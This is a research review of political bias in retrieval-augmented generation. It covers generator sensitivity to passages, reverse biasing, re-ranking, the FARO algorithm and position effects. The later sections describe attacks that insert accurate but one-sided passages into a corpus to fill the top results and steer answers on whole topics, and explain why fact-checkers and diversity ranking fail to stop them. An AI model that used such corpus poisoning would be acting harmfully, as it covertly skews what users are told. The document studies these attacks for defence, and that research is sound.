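The evidence is neutral but the answers still lean left, because balancing the passages removes only the slant they add. To bring R to 0, E must be 0.3 / 0.5 = +0.6, which means 80 conservative passages for every 20 liberal ones.

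With a sensitivity of 0.2, the same generator would need E = +1.5, which is impossible because the score stops at +1. Kim and colleagues found this problem in Qwen 2 7B, whose slant was so strong and sensitivity so low that no choice of passages could balance it.

### How much slant neutral passages leave

The equation fits less well with real values of L. Llama 405B scored −0.81 without a passage, so the equation predicts strongly liberal answers when the passages are neutral. Yet its answers balanced at E = +0.04, so neutral passages left almost no slant. Kim and colleagues attribute such gaps to the error term, but for Llama 405B that term would have to be about +0.77, nearly as large in magnitude as L.

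The published scores allow a rough estimate of how each generator would score with neutral passages (E = 0). Two points are known for each generator: its score with the original embedder, at E = −0.43, and the value of E at which its score is 0. The slope of the line through these points estimates s, and the same line gives the estimated score at E = 0.

| Generator | Estimated s | Estimated score with neutral passages | Score predicted by a weighted average |
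|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | −0.24 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.93 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.00 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.29 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.10 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.54 | −0.29 | −0.37 |

The weighted average in the last column rests on a simple assumption: the generator follows the passage on a share s of the questions and answers the rest as it would have without one. The formula is then

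R = s × E + (1 − s) × L

so the generator's own slant matters less as its sensitivity rises. This version comes within about 0.1 of all six estimates. The original equation, without its error term, misses four of them by more than 0.5. It can also give impossible results: for Llama 8B with entirely liberal passages, it predicts −0.60 − 0.85 = −1.45.

A line through two points gives only a crude estimate, and with 200 questions a score near 0 has a margin of error of about ±0.14. Still, the estimates suggest that the effect of balanced retrieval depends heavily on the generator. Neutral passages would remove nearly all of Llama 405B's slant but only about 70 percent of Llama 8B's and 65 percent of Mistral's.

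Among the Llama models, size affected sensitivity to the passage more than it affected slant. Kim and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at following instructions, including the instruction to use the passage. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Means Left* that larger models gave more left-leaning answers on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice test, but the three Llama models show no such trend here. A large model can have a strong slant of its own and still be easy to balance with retrieval.

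### Correcting one slant with another

Kim and colleagues recommend "reverse biasing", or retrieving passages that lean the opposite way politically from the generator. For Llama 8B, the target of +0.40 could mean 70 conservative passages and 30 liberal ones in every hundred.

The problem is that this corrects a slanted model by giving it slanted evidence. A user who asked about the minimum wage would be more likely to get a source that opposed an increase than one that supported it, for reasons unrelated to the minimum wage. If the system displayed its sources, anyone who opened them would see the slant in the evidence but not the slant in the model that it was meant to offset. L is also an average over many issues. A generator might lean left on climate policy and not at all on trade, but an embedder trained to favour conservative passages would push its answers on both in the same direction.

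The argument for reverse biasing is that the answer should be fair, since that is what the user reads. Most earlier work tried to make only the retriever fair, but Kim and colleagues point out that a system built from fair components can still be unfair. They chose questions on which either answer could be factually correct, so that moving the answers politically to the right would not make them less accurate.

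The practical argument for retraining the embedder is that it is the easiest component to change. GTE-base has 109 million parameters, and each retrained version took less than two hours on one graphics processor. Retraining a generator thousands of times larger would take much more computation and might damage its other abilities. Removing documents from the corpus would lose information.

This case is strongest for a system that shows users only the answer. If users also read the sources, they see the slanted selection too, and a more sensitive generator may be a better remedy. Llama 405B needed passages at only +0.04 to produce neutral answers, so neutral evidence and neutral answers hardly conflicted. But a more sensitive generator also follows one-sided evidence more closely.

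Reverse biasing has to match the generator, too. By the estimates above, passages that balanced Llama 8B would push Llama 405B to about +0.36, so a company that upgraded its generator but kept the old embedder could turn a balanced system into a conservative-leaning one. Changes in the corpus did less harm. In a test with 2,564 documents, split evenly between the sides, the embedder that balanced Llama 405B kept its answers near 0 when the split shifted slightly. Kim and colleagues offer no way to calculate the right embedder in advance, so a developer would have to find it by trial, on questions like those users ask.

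### Probabilistic re-ranking

Retraining is also an awkward way to set the slant of retrieval, because nobody knows an embedder's score until they have trained and tested it. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, in *ReFaRAG*, replaced it with a random draw. They divided the corpus into a liberal part and a conservative part, and an unmodified embedder found the best passage in each. The re-ranker then passed on the conservative passage with probability m and the liberal one otherwise. The expected retrieval score is

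E = 2m − 1

so m = 0.5 gives 0 and m = 0.7 gives +0.40. Dividing the corpus guarantees a candidate from each side. In a single corpus, a slanted embedder might rank dozens of liberal passages above the first conservative one.

The researchers tried this with four generators and 200 new questions, also based on TwinViews. The answers' stance scores again rose roughly linearly with the passages' scores. Under ordinary retrieval, which had a score of −0.17, Llama 8B went from −0.74 without a passage to −0.33 with one, and Qwen 2.5 7B from −0.83 to −0.40. The passages were TwinViews statements, like the answer options, so they were probably easier to match to the options than a news article would be. In their follow-up on fairness-aware retrieval, Zhao and colleagues found similar drops with another set of questions. There they estimate L and the error together as a single number, so they don't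 rely on the generator's score without a passage.

That score can also mislead because each refusal counts as 0. Without a passage, Gemma 9B refused to choose on 85.5 percent of the questions. Its overall score of −0.145 means that its answers to the other 14.5 percent must all have been liberal, even though the score looks nearly balanced. With a passage, it refused only 8 percent and scored −0.20. Its overall score thus moved slightly further from 0, while its score among actual answers moved much closer, from −1 to about −0.22. Mistral's overall score also moved further from 0, from −0.22 to −0.355, while its score among actual answers moved closer, from about −0.83 to −0.36.

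Kim and colleagues describe Gemma as close to the political centre, and their figure of −0.14 for the same 9B model may also be partly due to refusals. The comparison is uncertain because their figure of −0.81 for Mistral shows no sign of refusals.

Zhao and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in refusals. A generator may infer the user's beliefs from the passage and go along with them, or the added text may weaken the effect of its refusal training. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

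Probabilistic re-ranking leaves the embedder's search ability intact and makes the slant easy to adjust. But it requires political labels for the whole corpus, and the draw will sometimes discard the more relevant of the two passages. If a live system made a new draw for each request, two people who asked the same question could get opposite passages and opposite answers.

### Forced choices and older generators

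A generator that must choose between two options cannot present both sides in a single answer, as it could in full sentences. The most it can do is pick the liberal and conservative options about equally often across answers. A test of one format is therefore weak evidence about the other. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that forced choices change models' answers but that studies disagree about the direction of the change.

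In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) compared multiple-choice and written answers on ten political topics. Across seven open-weight models, the two formats put the model on the same side of an issue in 70.6 percent of matched cases, and the correlation between the scores was 0.58. A system tuned to score 0 on multiple-choice questions could therefore lean one way in its written answers. Yang and colleagues scored written answers instead when they tested a quota.

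A generator's slant also varies with how the question is asked. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked the same questions in each side's vocabulary, with "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. Changing the wording switched open-weight models to the other side of the issue in 16.9 percent of pairs, and closed models in 4.2 percent. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues with several kinds of prompt, and the stance stayed the same in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Kim and colleagues and the ReFaRAG team used neutrally worded questions, so a retrieval score that balanced their systems might not balance the answers when users phrase questions in partisan terms.

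Both experiments also use only two political groups. Kim and colleagues suggest that a system with more groups could combine embedders trained on each pair of groups, but they did not test this. Both teams gave the generator only one passage at a time. Most real systems give it several, and the order of the passages can also matter.

The generators date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared Gemma 2 27B, one of the six that Kim and colleagues used, with its successor of the same size. Changing a user's profile from "conservative" to "liberal" moved the older model's answers by 1.11 points on a five-point scale and the newer one's by 1.47. The test involved no retrieval, so it doesn't give a new value for s, but it suggests that a model's response to political cues can change between versions. If so, a developer would have to measure the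 sensitivity again after each upgrade.

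## Experiments with several passages in different orders

In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao and colleagues extended their one-passage experiments to two, three and five passages. Because a passage's influence depends on its place in the order, equal numbers of liberal and conservative passages don't guarantee balanced answers.

### More passages under ordinary retrieval

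The political corpus had a bias score of 0, and the top-ranked passages leaned only slightly liberal, at −0.12. The generators were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. As before, each had to choose between a liberal and a conservative answer. The table gives the bias scores of the answers, with nonzero refusal rates in brackets.

| Generator | No passage | One | Two | Three | Five |
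|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.72 | −0.30 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| Qwen | −0.80 | −0.32 | −0.38 | −0.47 | −0.42 |
| Mistral | −0.225 (65.5%) | −0.32 | −0.35 (1%) | −0.36 (3%) | −0.365 (4.5%) |
| Gemma | −0.10 (89%) | −0.165 (15.5%) | −0.145 (16.5%) | −0.175 (26.5%) | −0.135 (33.5%) |

Llama's score went from −0.72 without passages to −0.25 with five, and Qwen's from −0.80 to −0.42. Nearly all of the change came with the first passage. Adding more barely changed Llama's score, while Qwen's moved back toward the left. A set of five passages usually includes both sides, which may let Qwen's own slant influence its answers more.

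The one-passage scores agree well with those of Kim and colleagues, who used a different corpus. Subtracting the effect of the retriever's −0.12 lean, using sensitivities estimated from their data, leaves about −0.23 for Llama, −0.13 for Gemma and −0.26 for Mistral, compared with earlier estimates of −0.24, −0.13 and −0.29 for neutral passages. So in both experiments, these generators would still lean left with neutral evidence.

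### How refusals distort the comparison

As in the ReFaRAG tests, a drop in refusals makes Mistral's result harder to interpret. Its score went from −0.225 without passages to −0.365 with five, while its refusals, which count as 0, fell from 65.5 to 4.5 percent. When Mistral answered, it chose the liberal option 83 percent of the time without passages and 69 percent with five.

The comparison is still unfair when refusals are left out, because the two percentages come from different sets of questions. Without passages, Mistral answered only about a third of the questions, and those may not be typical. If it had answered the rest, its score could have been anywhere from −0.88 (if all those answers were liberal) to +0.43 (if all were conservative). The published scores therefore don't show whether five passages moved Mistral to the left or to the right. A fairer test would compare only the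 questions that Mistral answered both with and without passages.

Gemma, by contrast, refused more often as the number of passages grew. With five passages, a third of its responses were refusals, and about 60 percent of its actual answers were liberal. Its score of −0.135 therefore looks closer to balanced than its answers were.

A generator may also refuse one side more often than the other. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, gave three small models matched prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones. Most of the standard bias detectors that could tell responses apart rated the refusals as unbiased, so the group that Llama refused more often appeared to face less bias. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used matched pairs of prompts to test for political bias in questions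 about international conflicts. One model, Qwen3.5-397B, fully refused exactly one prompt of the pair in 12.2 percent of cases.

Uneven refusals could also distort estimates of how strongly a generator responds to its passages. Suppose a generator follows liberal passages but refuses to answer when given conservative ones. Its score would rise from −1 for liberal passages to 0 for conservative ones, half the change expected if it followed both. It would seem only moderately sensitive to the evidence, even though it never gave a conservative answer. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias among completed answers. In a retrieval experiment, this would mean reporting a refusal rate for each mix of passages.

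### Setting the slant at each position

Ordinary retrieval doesn't show how much each position contributes, because the search determines which passage appears there. Zhao and colleagues therefore used ReFaRAG's random draw to set the bias score separately at each position.

With two passages they tried six settings per position, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.4, for a total of 36 combinations. With three passages they tried four settings per position (64 combinations), and with five only the two extremes (32 combinations). They ran each combination on a set of questions and fitted a linear model to the results:

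R = w₁ × E₁ + w₂ × E₂ + … + wₖ × Eₖ + b

R is again the bias score of the answers, but each position now has its own passage score E and its own weight w, which measures how much R changes with E. The intercept b is the predicted bias score when the passages in all positions are neutral, so it includes the generator's own slant.

Take an invented generator with weights of 0.4 and 0.2 and an intercept of −0.3. If the first passage leans right and the second leans left, then

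R = 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) − 0.3 = −0.1

The four possible pairs give:

| First passage | Second passage | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | +0.3 |
| Right | Left | −0.1 |
| Left | Right | −0.5 |
| Left | Left | −0.9 |

One passage from each side gives −0.1 in one order and −0.5 in the other. Using each order half of the time would average −0.3, which is the intercept. Shuffling thus removes the advantage of either side's position but not the generator's slant. To reach 0, the evidence as a whole has to lean right. One way is to put a right-leaning passage first for every question and another one second for a quarter of them, which makes E₂ equal to −0.5:

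R = 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) − 0.3 = 0

Each passage in this corpus counts as either liberal or conservative, so a question with three or five passages always has more from one side. The two sides can be balanced only across questions.

### How well the weighted sum predicts

To test the model, Zhao and colleagues fitted it to some of the combinations and used it to predict the scores of the others. They measured the fit with R² (unrelated to the bias score R), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average score. In the political tests, R² ranged from 0.899 to 0.987. They ran the same experiments on gender bias and counted the predictions as successful in 17 of the 24 settings overall. The failures were evidently in the gender tests, since the political fits were all high.

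A model with a high R² can still make errors large enough to matter for balance. R² measures errors relative to the variation in scores, which is wide here because the grid runs from all-liberal to all-conservative passages. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.4, the typical error would be about 0.13 at an R² of 0.899 and about 0.05 at an R² of 0.987. A system that aims for a score within 0.1 of zero could miss if it used the model with the lower R².

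The weighted sum assumes that each passage has the same effect whatever the others contain. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) provides some evidence against this. Models received passages that opposed their initial answers to yes-or-no questions. Paraphrases of a single passage changed DeepSeek-R1-8B's answer in 76.5 percent of cases, and different passages on the same side did so in 67.6 percent. Repetition had less effect when the prompt already contained a passage from each side, at least on Llama 3.1 70B. A sum with one weight per position can't represent such interactions between passages. It may predict answers well in an experiment where the passages differ from one another, but less well on a news archive full of near-identical wire stories.

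### Which positions count most

In the political tests, the early passages had the most influence on Llama and Gemma. Passages at the beginning and end had more influence on Mistral, while influence on Qwen was fairly even across positions. Reversing a balanced pair should therefore shift Llama's average score more than Qwen's. With more passages, each one had less influence.

Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns with different sets of political questions, though the exact weights varied. The patterns changed in the gender tests, where Qwen gave more weight to later passages and Gemma's weights were more even. A few weights in the five-passage gender tests were negative, meaning that a passage favouring one group pushed the answers slightly toward the other. The researchers suggest redundant or conflicting passages as a cause.

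Reimer and colleagues chose alternation for their competition runs. When the weights decline from one position to the next, this method favours the side with the most relevant passage, because that side starts. If four positions have weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the side that starts gets a total of 0.4 from positions 1 and 3, and the other side gets 0.25. The order A, B, B, A would narrow the gap, giving A 0.35 and B 0.30. With Qwen's even weights, neither order would favour one side much.

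Part of the apparent effect of position may be an effect of relevance. If the re-ranker takes each side's passages from best to worst, as such systems usually do, the first passage is likely to be the most relevant. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) separates the two effects by shuffling the passages. The generators relied most on the first passages when the passages were in order of relevance, but about equally on every position after a shuffle. The researchers think the short prompts may have contributed to this even reliance.

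*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about texts with conflicting perspectives. It estimates each text's influence from how much the answer changes when that text is added to various combinations of the others. Even after the texts were shuffled, the first of six accounted for 47 percent of the influence on Llama 3.1 8B, and the last four together for about 25 percent. The figures for a newer model, GPT-OSS-20B, were similar. This test is closer to political retrieval because the texts disagree, so at least some of Llama's emphasis on early texts is probably a real effect of position.

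The effect of passage order also depends on wording. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Gemma 4 pairs of short texts that recommended different answers, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and swapped both the order and the roles of the two words. The answer in the first text had an advantage in all ten versions of the test, but the size of the advantage varied. Moving an answer from second place to first multiplied its odds by about 1.4 in one version and 5.9 in another. The advantage was generally larger when the two texts were identical except for the answer. When one text was framed as an official guideline and the other as a recent update, that framing mattered about four times as much as the order. The test covered only 13 word pairs, but the results suggest that developers should measure position weights with the same prompt and kind of documents that their system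 will use.

### The same evidence in reverse

An average can also hide how many individual answers depend on the order. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) tested six open models on 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one document supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. Average accuracy was 82.5 percent with the supporting document first and 71.4 percent with it second. Reversing the documents changed between 11.4 and 25.2 percent of the answers, depending on the model.

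For Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy differed by two points between the two orders, but at least 11 percent of its answers changed. Most of the changes must have cancelled out, with some answers becoming correct and others incorrect. Changes in political answers could cancel out in the same way. If reversing the order turned ten liberal answers conservative and ten conservative answers liberal, the bias score would stay the same, and so would any weights estimated from it. So an even set of weights, like Qwen 2.5's in the political tests, doesn't prove that order has no effect on the answer a person gets.

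The effect of order can be much larger in legal cases. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models judged cases after reading an argument from each party, and reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the outcome in 11 to 58 percent of trials, depending on the model. By contrast, Naphade gave Llama 3.1 70B one passage from each side of a controversial question and found that it was only 3.5 percent more likely to keep its initial answer when the passage that agreed with that answer came first.

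*Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) argues that passage order matters little in practice. It found that random order gave the same accuracy as more careful arrangements, partly because real searches return misleading passages along with useful ones, so moving high-ranked passages into influential positions can promote both. This is a good reason not to spend much effort on ordering passages for accuracy. It is weaker evidence about political slant, because the study's questions had correct answers and average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change.

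Passage order may affect newer models less. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that order generally made less difference to models trained to reason before answering, and least of all to OpenAI's o3-mini. The four generators in the political tests are older and were not trained this way, so their weights may overstate the effect in current systems.

None of these tests used long written answers about politics. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, came closer by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles on abortion. In each set, one article supported abortion rights, one was neutral and one was opposed. Ma asked for a short, neutral overview of each set, with the articles in each of the six possible orders. The overviews were closer in meaning to an article when it came first, whatever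 its stance. The difference was 0.02 to 0.04 on BERTScore. Measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no reliable effect. Ma didn't measure the stance of the overviews, so it is unclear whether a reader would notice any slant.

### How FARO chooses passages

Once the weights are known, a system can use them to choose passages. Zhao and colleagues do this with an algorithm called FARO, after the initials of their title. It starts with 20 candidate passages for each question, each with a relevance score and a label: +1 for conservative or −1 for liberal. It then looks for the selection and order that give the highest value of

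total relevance − λ × R²

where R is the bias score that the weighted sum predicts for the whole set of questions. Squaring R penalises a lean in either direction, and penalises a large lean much more than a small one. The number λ sets how much relevance the system will give up for balance.

Choosing the passages is difficult because R depends on all the questions together. Whether question 12 should get a conservative passage, for example, depends on what the other questions get. Two passages can be chosen and ordered from 20 candidates in 380 ways, so a set of ten questions has more than 10²⁵ possible plans.

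FARO gets around this by replacing the curve R² with a straight line that touches it at one point. For any number θ,

R² ≥ 2θR − θ²

and the two sides are equal when θ = R. With θ fixed, the penalty is simply a multiple of R plus a constant. R is itself a sum over passages, so the calculation splits into a separate problem for each question. Each passage gets an adjusted score for each position p:

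adjusted score = relevance − (μ / number of questions) × wₚ × label

Here μ stands for 2λθ. A negative μ favours conservative passages and a positive one favours liberal passages. The adjustment is larger in positions with more weight.

Suppose there are 200 questions, μ is −20 and the weights are 0.4 and 0.2, as in the earlier example. A conservative passage then gains 0.04 in first place and 0.02 in second, and a liberal passage loses the same amounts. For one question with three candidates, the scores might be:

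| Passage | Relevance | Adjusted, first place | Adjusted, second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (liberal) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| B (liberal) | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| C (conservative) | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The system would choose A and B if it used relevance alone. The best arrangement under the adjusted scores is C followed by A, with a total adjusted score of 1.68. This puts a conservative passage first, where it has more influence, and lowers the total relevance only from 1.69 to 1.66. Filling a fixed number of positions from a list of candidates is an assignment problem, which a standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, solves exactly.

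Nobody knows the best μ in advance, so FARO repeats the process for 81 values from −20 to 20. Each value produces a complete plan for all the questions. FARO predicts each plan's bias score, discards plans with scores more than 0.1 from zero, and picks the most relevant of the rest. The search may miss the best plan, because some arrangements don't rank first for any value of μ.

Total relevance is the same in any order, so FARO can rearrange the chosen passages without lowering the relevance score. If a generator depends mainly on the first passage, reordering can shift its answers without removing any sources. But it can also put a less relevant passage first, and the score won't reflect that.

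The researchers compared FARO with linear programming, a standard optimisation method that applies the 0.1 limit directly. The two achieved similar relevance. FARO sometimes found a plan within the limit when linear programming did not, and linear programming slowed down more as the number of questions and candidates grew. Linear programming also has to start again if the limit changes, whereas FARO can choose from the plans it has already made.

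### Political results and misses

A plan's predicted score has to be tested against the answers the generator actually writes. In the final version of the study, from November 2026, FARO brought the measured bias score within 0.1 of zero in eight of the 12 political settings. It succeeded for Llama and Mistral with two, three and five passages, and for Qwen with three and five, but not for Qwen with two or for Gemma with any of the three.

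Gemma's failure is surprising because its scores under ordinary retrieval, between −0.135 and −0.175, needed the smallest correction. Its refusals may partly explain the failure. Gemma refused up to a third of the questions, and if its refusal rate depends on which passages it receives, a weighted sum fitted to the average score could easily be slightly wrong.

The first version, from May 2026, gave nearly the opposite result. Gemma finished between 0.01 and 0.04, Llama between −0.21 and −0.29, and Mistral between −0.41 and −0.44. Qwen finished between −0.57 and −0.62, further left than the −0.38 to −0.47 it scored under ordinary retrieval. The explanation at the time was that retrieval has limited power over a generator with a strong slant. That could explain why a correction was too small, but not why Qwen moved in the wrong direction. The revised results also count against this explanation,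 since the method now works for Mistral and in two of the three settings for Qwen.

The change between versions and the small size of the test are both reasons to treat the exact list of successes with caution. The political scores come in steps of 0.005, which suggests about 200 questions, so the margin of error is again about ±0.14. A plan that comes within 0.1 of its target on one set of questions could miss by more on a similar set.

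### Balance across questions

FARO limits only the average over a set of questions, so individual answers may stay one-sided. For example, the invented generator would average 0 if three-quarters of the questions got two right-leaning passages (+0.3) and the rest got two left-leaning ones (−0.9).

The one-sided answers may also cluster by topic. FARO minimizes the loss of relevance, so it swaps in conservative passages mainly where they are nearly as relevant as the liberal ones. If the corpus had highly relevant conservative passages on taxes but less relevant ones on climate policy, the tax questions would get most of the conservative evidence, while the climate questions would keep their liberal passages. The overall score could then be 0 even though each topic leaned consistently one way.

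Keeping the average balanced is harder in a live system, because questions arrive one at a time and not as a complete set. A developer could find a good μ on sample questions and apply the same adjustment to each new one, since the adjusted scores don't depend on what other people ask. But the average would stay balanced only if users asked about the same mix of topics as the sample. During an election campaign dominated by immigration, the same rule could produce answers that leaned well to one side.

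## Experiments that add true but one-sided passages

In the experiments so far, researchers controlled which passages the generator received. Someone outside the system has less control, but may be able to add passages to the corpus by editing a wiki, posting on a site that a crawler visits or uploading files to a shared archive. If that person adds enough accurate passages for one side, passages for the other side can drop out of the top-k even though they remain in the corpus unchanged.

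A small change to the corpus can have a large effect on the top-k passages. Suppose ten passages discuss a carbon tax, five for and five against, and the retriever returns the five most relevant. Someone then adds five more in favour, each more relevant to the question than any of the original ten. The corpus now has a bias score of (10 − 5) / 15 = +0.33, but the top five are all in favour and have a score of +1.

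Wu and Saxena, who call adding true but one-sided passages "epistemic bias injection", describe three properties that the passages need. They must match the question more closely than ordinary passages do, or the retriever won't select them. They must lean further toward one side of the debate, or they won't change the answer. They must also be accurate, so that a fact-checker has no reason to reject them. An older attack, BadRAG, also steered answers by selecting facts, but Yang and colleagues explain that it was built around special triggers. Accurate one-sided passages work on ordinary questions without a trigger.

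### Filling the top five

Wu and Saxena used 452 open-ended questions and a collection of 4,662 Wikipedia pages relevant to them. For each question, they added 1, 5 or 10 passages that favoured one side, then repeated the test for the other side. A language model wrote these passages without access to the collection or to the retriever's embedder. About three-quarters of the added passages were both more relevant and more one-sided than the ordinary passages. The retriever passed on five passages per question.

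A single added passage filled 19 or 20 percent of the top-five places, depending on the side it favoured. One passage can fill at most 20 percent, so it reached the top five almost every time. Five added passages filled 92 to 93 percent of the places, and ten filled 97 to 98 percent. Recall, which measures how well the top five recovered relevant ordinary passages, fell from 0.64 to 0.54 with one added passage, to 0.06 or 0.07 with five, and to 0.01 or 0.02 with ten.

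The collection was small, with about ten ordinary pages per question, so ten additions roughly doubled the material on each subject. On the open web they would compete with far more pages, but an added passage only has to outrank the few ordinary passages that would otherwise reach the top five, so the size of the corpus matters less than it may seem. In a second collection, built from Reddit conversations, ten additions equaled only a fifth of the ordinary passages per question. The answers still shifted, though less than with the Wikipedia pages. Wu and Saxena attribute the difference partly to the questions, which were less open to opposing views.

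### How far the answers moved

Wu and Saxena measured the answers with the polarization score, which is a text's position along the main line of disagreement in embedding space. Before they added any one-sided passages, the answers were 0.060 from neutral on average. Wu and Saxena reported each shift as a percentage of that distance. They did the same for the retrieved passages, whose usual distance was 0.044.

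| Passages added | Shift in retrieved passages | Shift in answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% to 75% | 67% to 92% |
| 5 | 257% to 357% | 125% to 203% |
| 10 | 257% to 357% | 132% to 203% |

The lower figure in each cell is for passages added on the negative side of the scale, and the higher figure is for passages added on the positive side. A shift of 203 percent means that an answer moved by about twice its usual distance from neutral, so an answer that began 0.06 on the negative side would end about 0.06 on the positive side. With a shift of 125 percent, an answer that began 0.06 on the side opposite the added passages would end just past neutral.

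These percentages are large because the baseline is so small. In absolute terms, adding five passages moved the answers by 0.075 to 0.12 on a scale from −1 to +1. Texts on the same question lie close together in embedding space, so even a small distance may reflect a clear difference in stance, but nobody has established how large a shift a reader would notice. The check against GPT-5.2's ratings showed that the score puts passages in roughly the right order. It didn't show how large a difference in stance a distance of 0.1 represents, and it didn't test answers. An answer that reports one side's arguments at length may also score as one-sided because it uses that side's vocabulary, even if it doesn't endorse the arguments.

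With both columns converted to absolute distances, the answers moved roughly 65 to 80 percent as far as the passages when five were added. When one was added, the answers moved 0.040 to 0.055, further than the average passage, which moved 0.025 to 0.033. The added passage was usually among the most relevant, so it probably came early in the prompt and may have had more influence than the other four. Ordinary variation could also account for part of the shift. Wu and Saxena define the shift as the size of the change, so any difference between two answers to the same question adds to it, although they generated each answer three times to reduce this problem.

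The prompt told the generator to think critically about the passages and form its own conclusion, not merely summarise them. This instruction didn't prevent the shift and may have enlarged it, because a model that has to reach a conclusion from five passages on one side may be less likely to present the other side.

Wu and Saxena gave the same passages to three generators: Llama 3 8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained to reason before answering, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. All three shifted by similar amounts despite their differences in size and training. In Kim and colleagues' one-passage experiments, by contrast, estimated sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 1.00 across generators. Those generators had to pick one of two answers, and the least sensitive were Gemma models, which Wu and Saxena didn't test. The contrast may therefore come from the answer format or the choice of models as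 much as from the number of passages.

### Shifting a whole topic

In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few altered documents could steer the answers to many related questions. They took more than 80 topics from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments for and against contested policies, and had GPT-4o write up to 40 questions on each. They edited five documents per topic and added text meant to raise their ranking. The share of passages with the chosen stance in the top three results of one widely used retriever rose by 22 to 26 percentage points.

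With that retriever, the answers changed by 0.48 to 0.50 on average on a scale from 0 (opposing) to 2 (supporting). Answers changed by 0.24 or 0.25 without any attack, so the attack itself added about 0.25, an eighth of the scale. In a study of 54 students, those who used the altered system rated vegetarianism at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.45 in the other group. They rated space colonisation at 0.59, compared with 0.76. Both differences were in the intended direction, but the study covered only two topics, with 27 people per group, so this is an early result.

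The usual technical defences gave only partial protection. The altered documents overlapped with ordinary ones in perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, so a strict limit would also have rejected many ordinary documents. Masking random words weakened the attack, but heavy masking also damaged normal retrieval. Re-ranking with a second model reduced the effect without removing it. The altered documents contained text aimed at the ranking model, which a defender can look for, but plain accurate passages may contain no such text.

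### Why fact-checking does not catch it

Wu and Saxena ran both kinds of passage through WikiCheck, an automatic fact-checker that compares claims with Wikipedia. It labels each sentence as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Leaving out the last group, they calculated

support ratio = supported / (supported + refuted)

The ratio was 0.63 for ordinary passages, and 0.73 and 0.79 for passages added on the two sides. A filter that rejected passages with low ratios would therefore have removed more ordinary passages than added ones. The share of sentences without enough information was about the same in both kinds of passage, so that label did not distinguish them either.

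WikiCheck was not very reliable here. It refuted 37 percent of the claims on which it reached a verdict in the ordinary passages, even though those passages came from Wikipedia. Wu and Saxena suggest that some sentences are true only in the context of their passage and look false when checked alone. The higher ratios therefore don't prove that the added passages were more accurate, and WikiCheck refuted about a quarter of their claims too. The human review by Yang and colleagues is stronger evidence that one-sided passages can be accurate.

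A better checker wouldn't solve the problem, though, for the same reason that the Harbor City answer would pass. Wu and Saxena give the example of the vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. The added passage says that several parents noticed persistent fatigue in their children after vaccination, and the answer then calls the vaccine generally safe but says that some experts worry about long-term side effects. The parents may well have reported this, but the passage leaves out how often unvaccinated children of the same age are tired.

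The same weakness appears outside RAG. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that 12 of 14 models accepted more than 65 percent of unsupported rumours after reading posts assembled from truthful fragments.

Some filters compare passages with one another instead of checking their claims. Yang and colleagues describe two such filters. TrustRAG groups passages by meaning and looks for outliers, while GRADA favours passages that resemble many others and demotes isolated ones. Accurate one-sided passages are on topic, so they won't necessarily be outliers. Several similar ones could form a dense group that GRADA favours, while a lone passage from the other side would look isolated.

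### What diversity ranking buys and costs

MMR penalises repetition, so it should limit how many similar added passages reach the top ranks. When Wu and Saxena added five passages, MMR cut those passages' share of the top five from over 90 percent to 22 or 23 percent.

That one passage is hard to remove because MMR selects the first passage by relevance alone. When Wu and Saxena added only one passage, MMR let it through as often as it could have with five. The passage took 19 percent of the places, about the same as under ordinary ranking. The surviving passage also tends to be the most relevant, so it will often appear first unless the system reorders its results, and some generators give extra weight to the first passage.

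The drawback of MMR is that it pushes out relevant passages, even when nobody has added anything. With one addition, its recall was 0.22 or 0.23, compared with 0.54 under plain similarity ranking. Its recall was higher only with five or more additions, when plain ranking recovered almost nothing. A system that always used MMR would lose nearly half its recall when there was no attack, in exchange for better recall during a large one. SMART, a more elaborate method that also takes contradictions between passages into account, gave almost the same results.

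### The BiasDef filter

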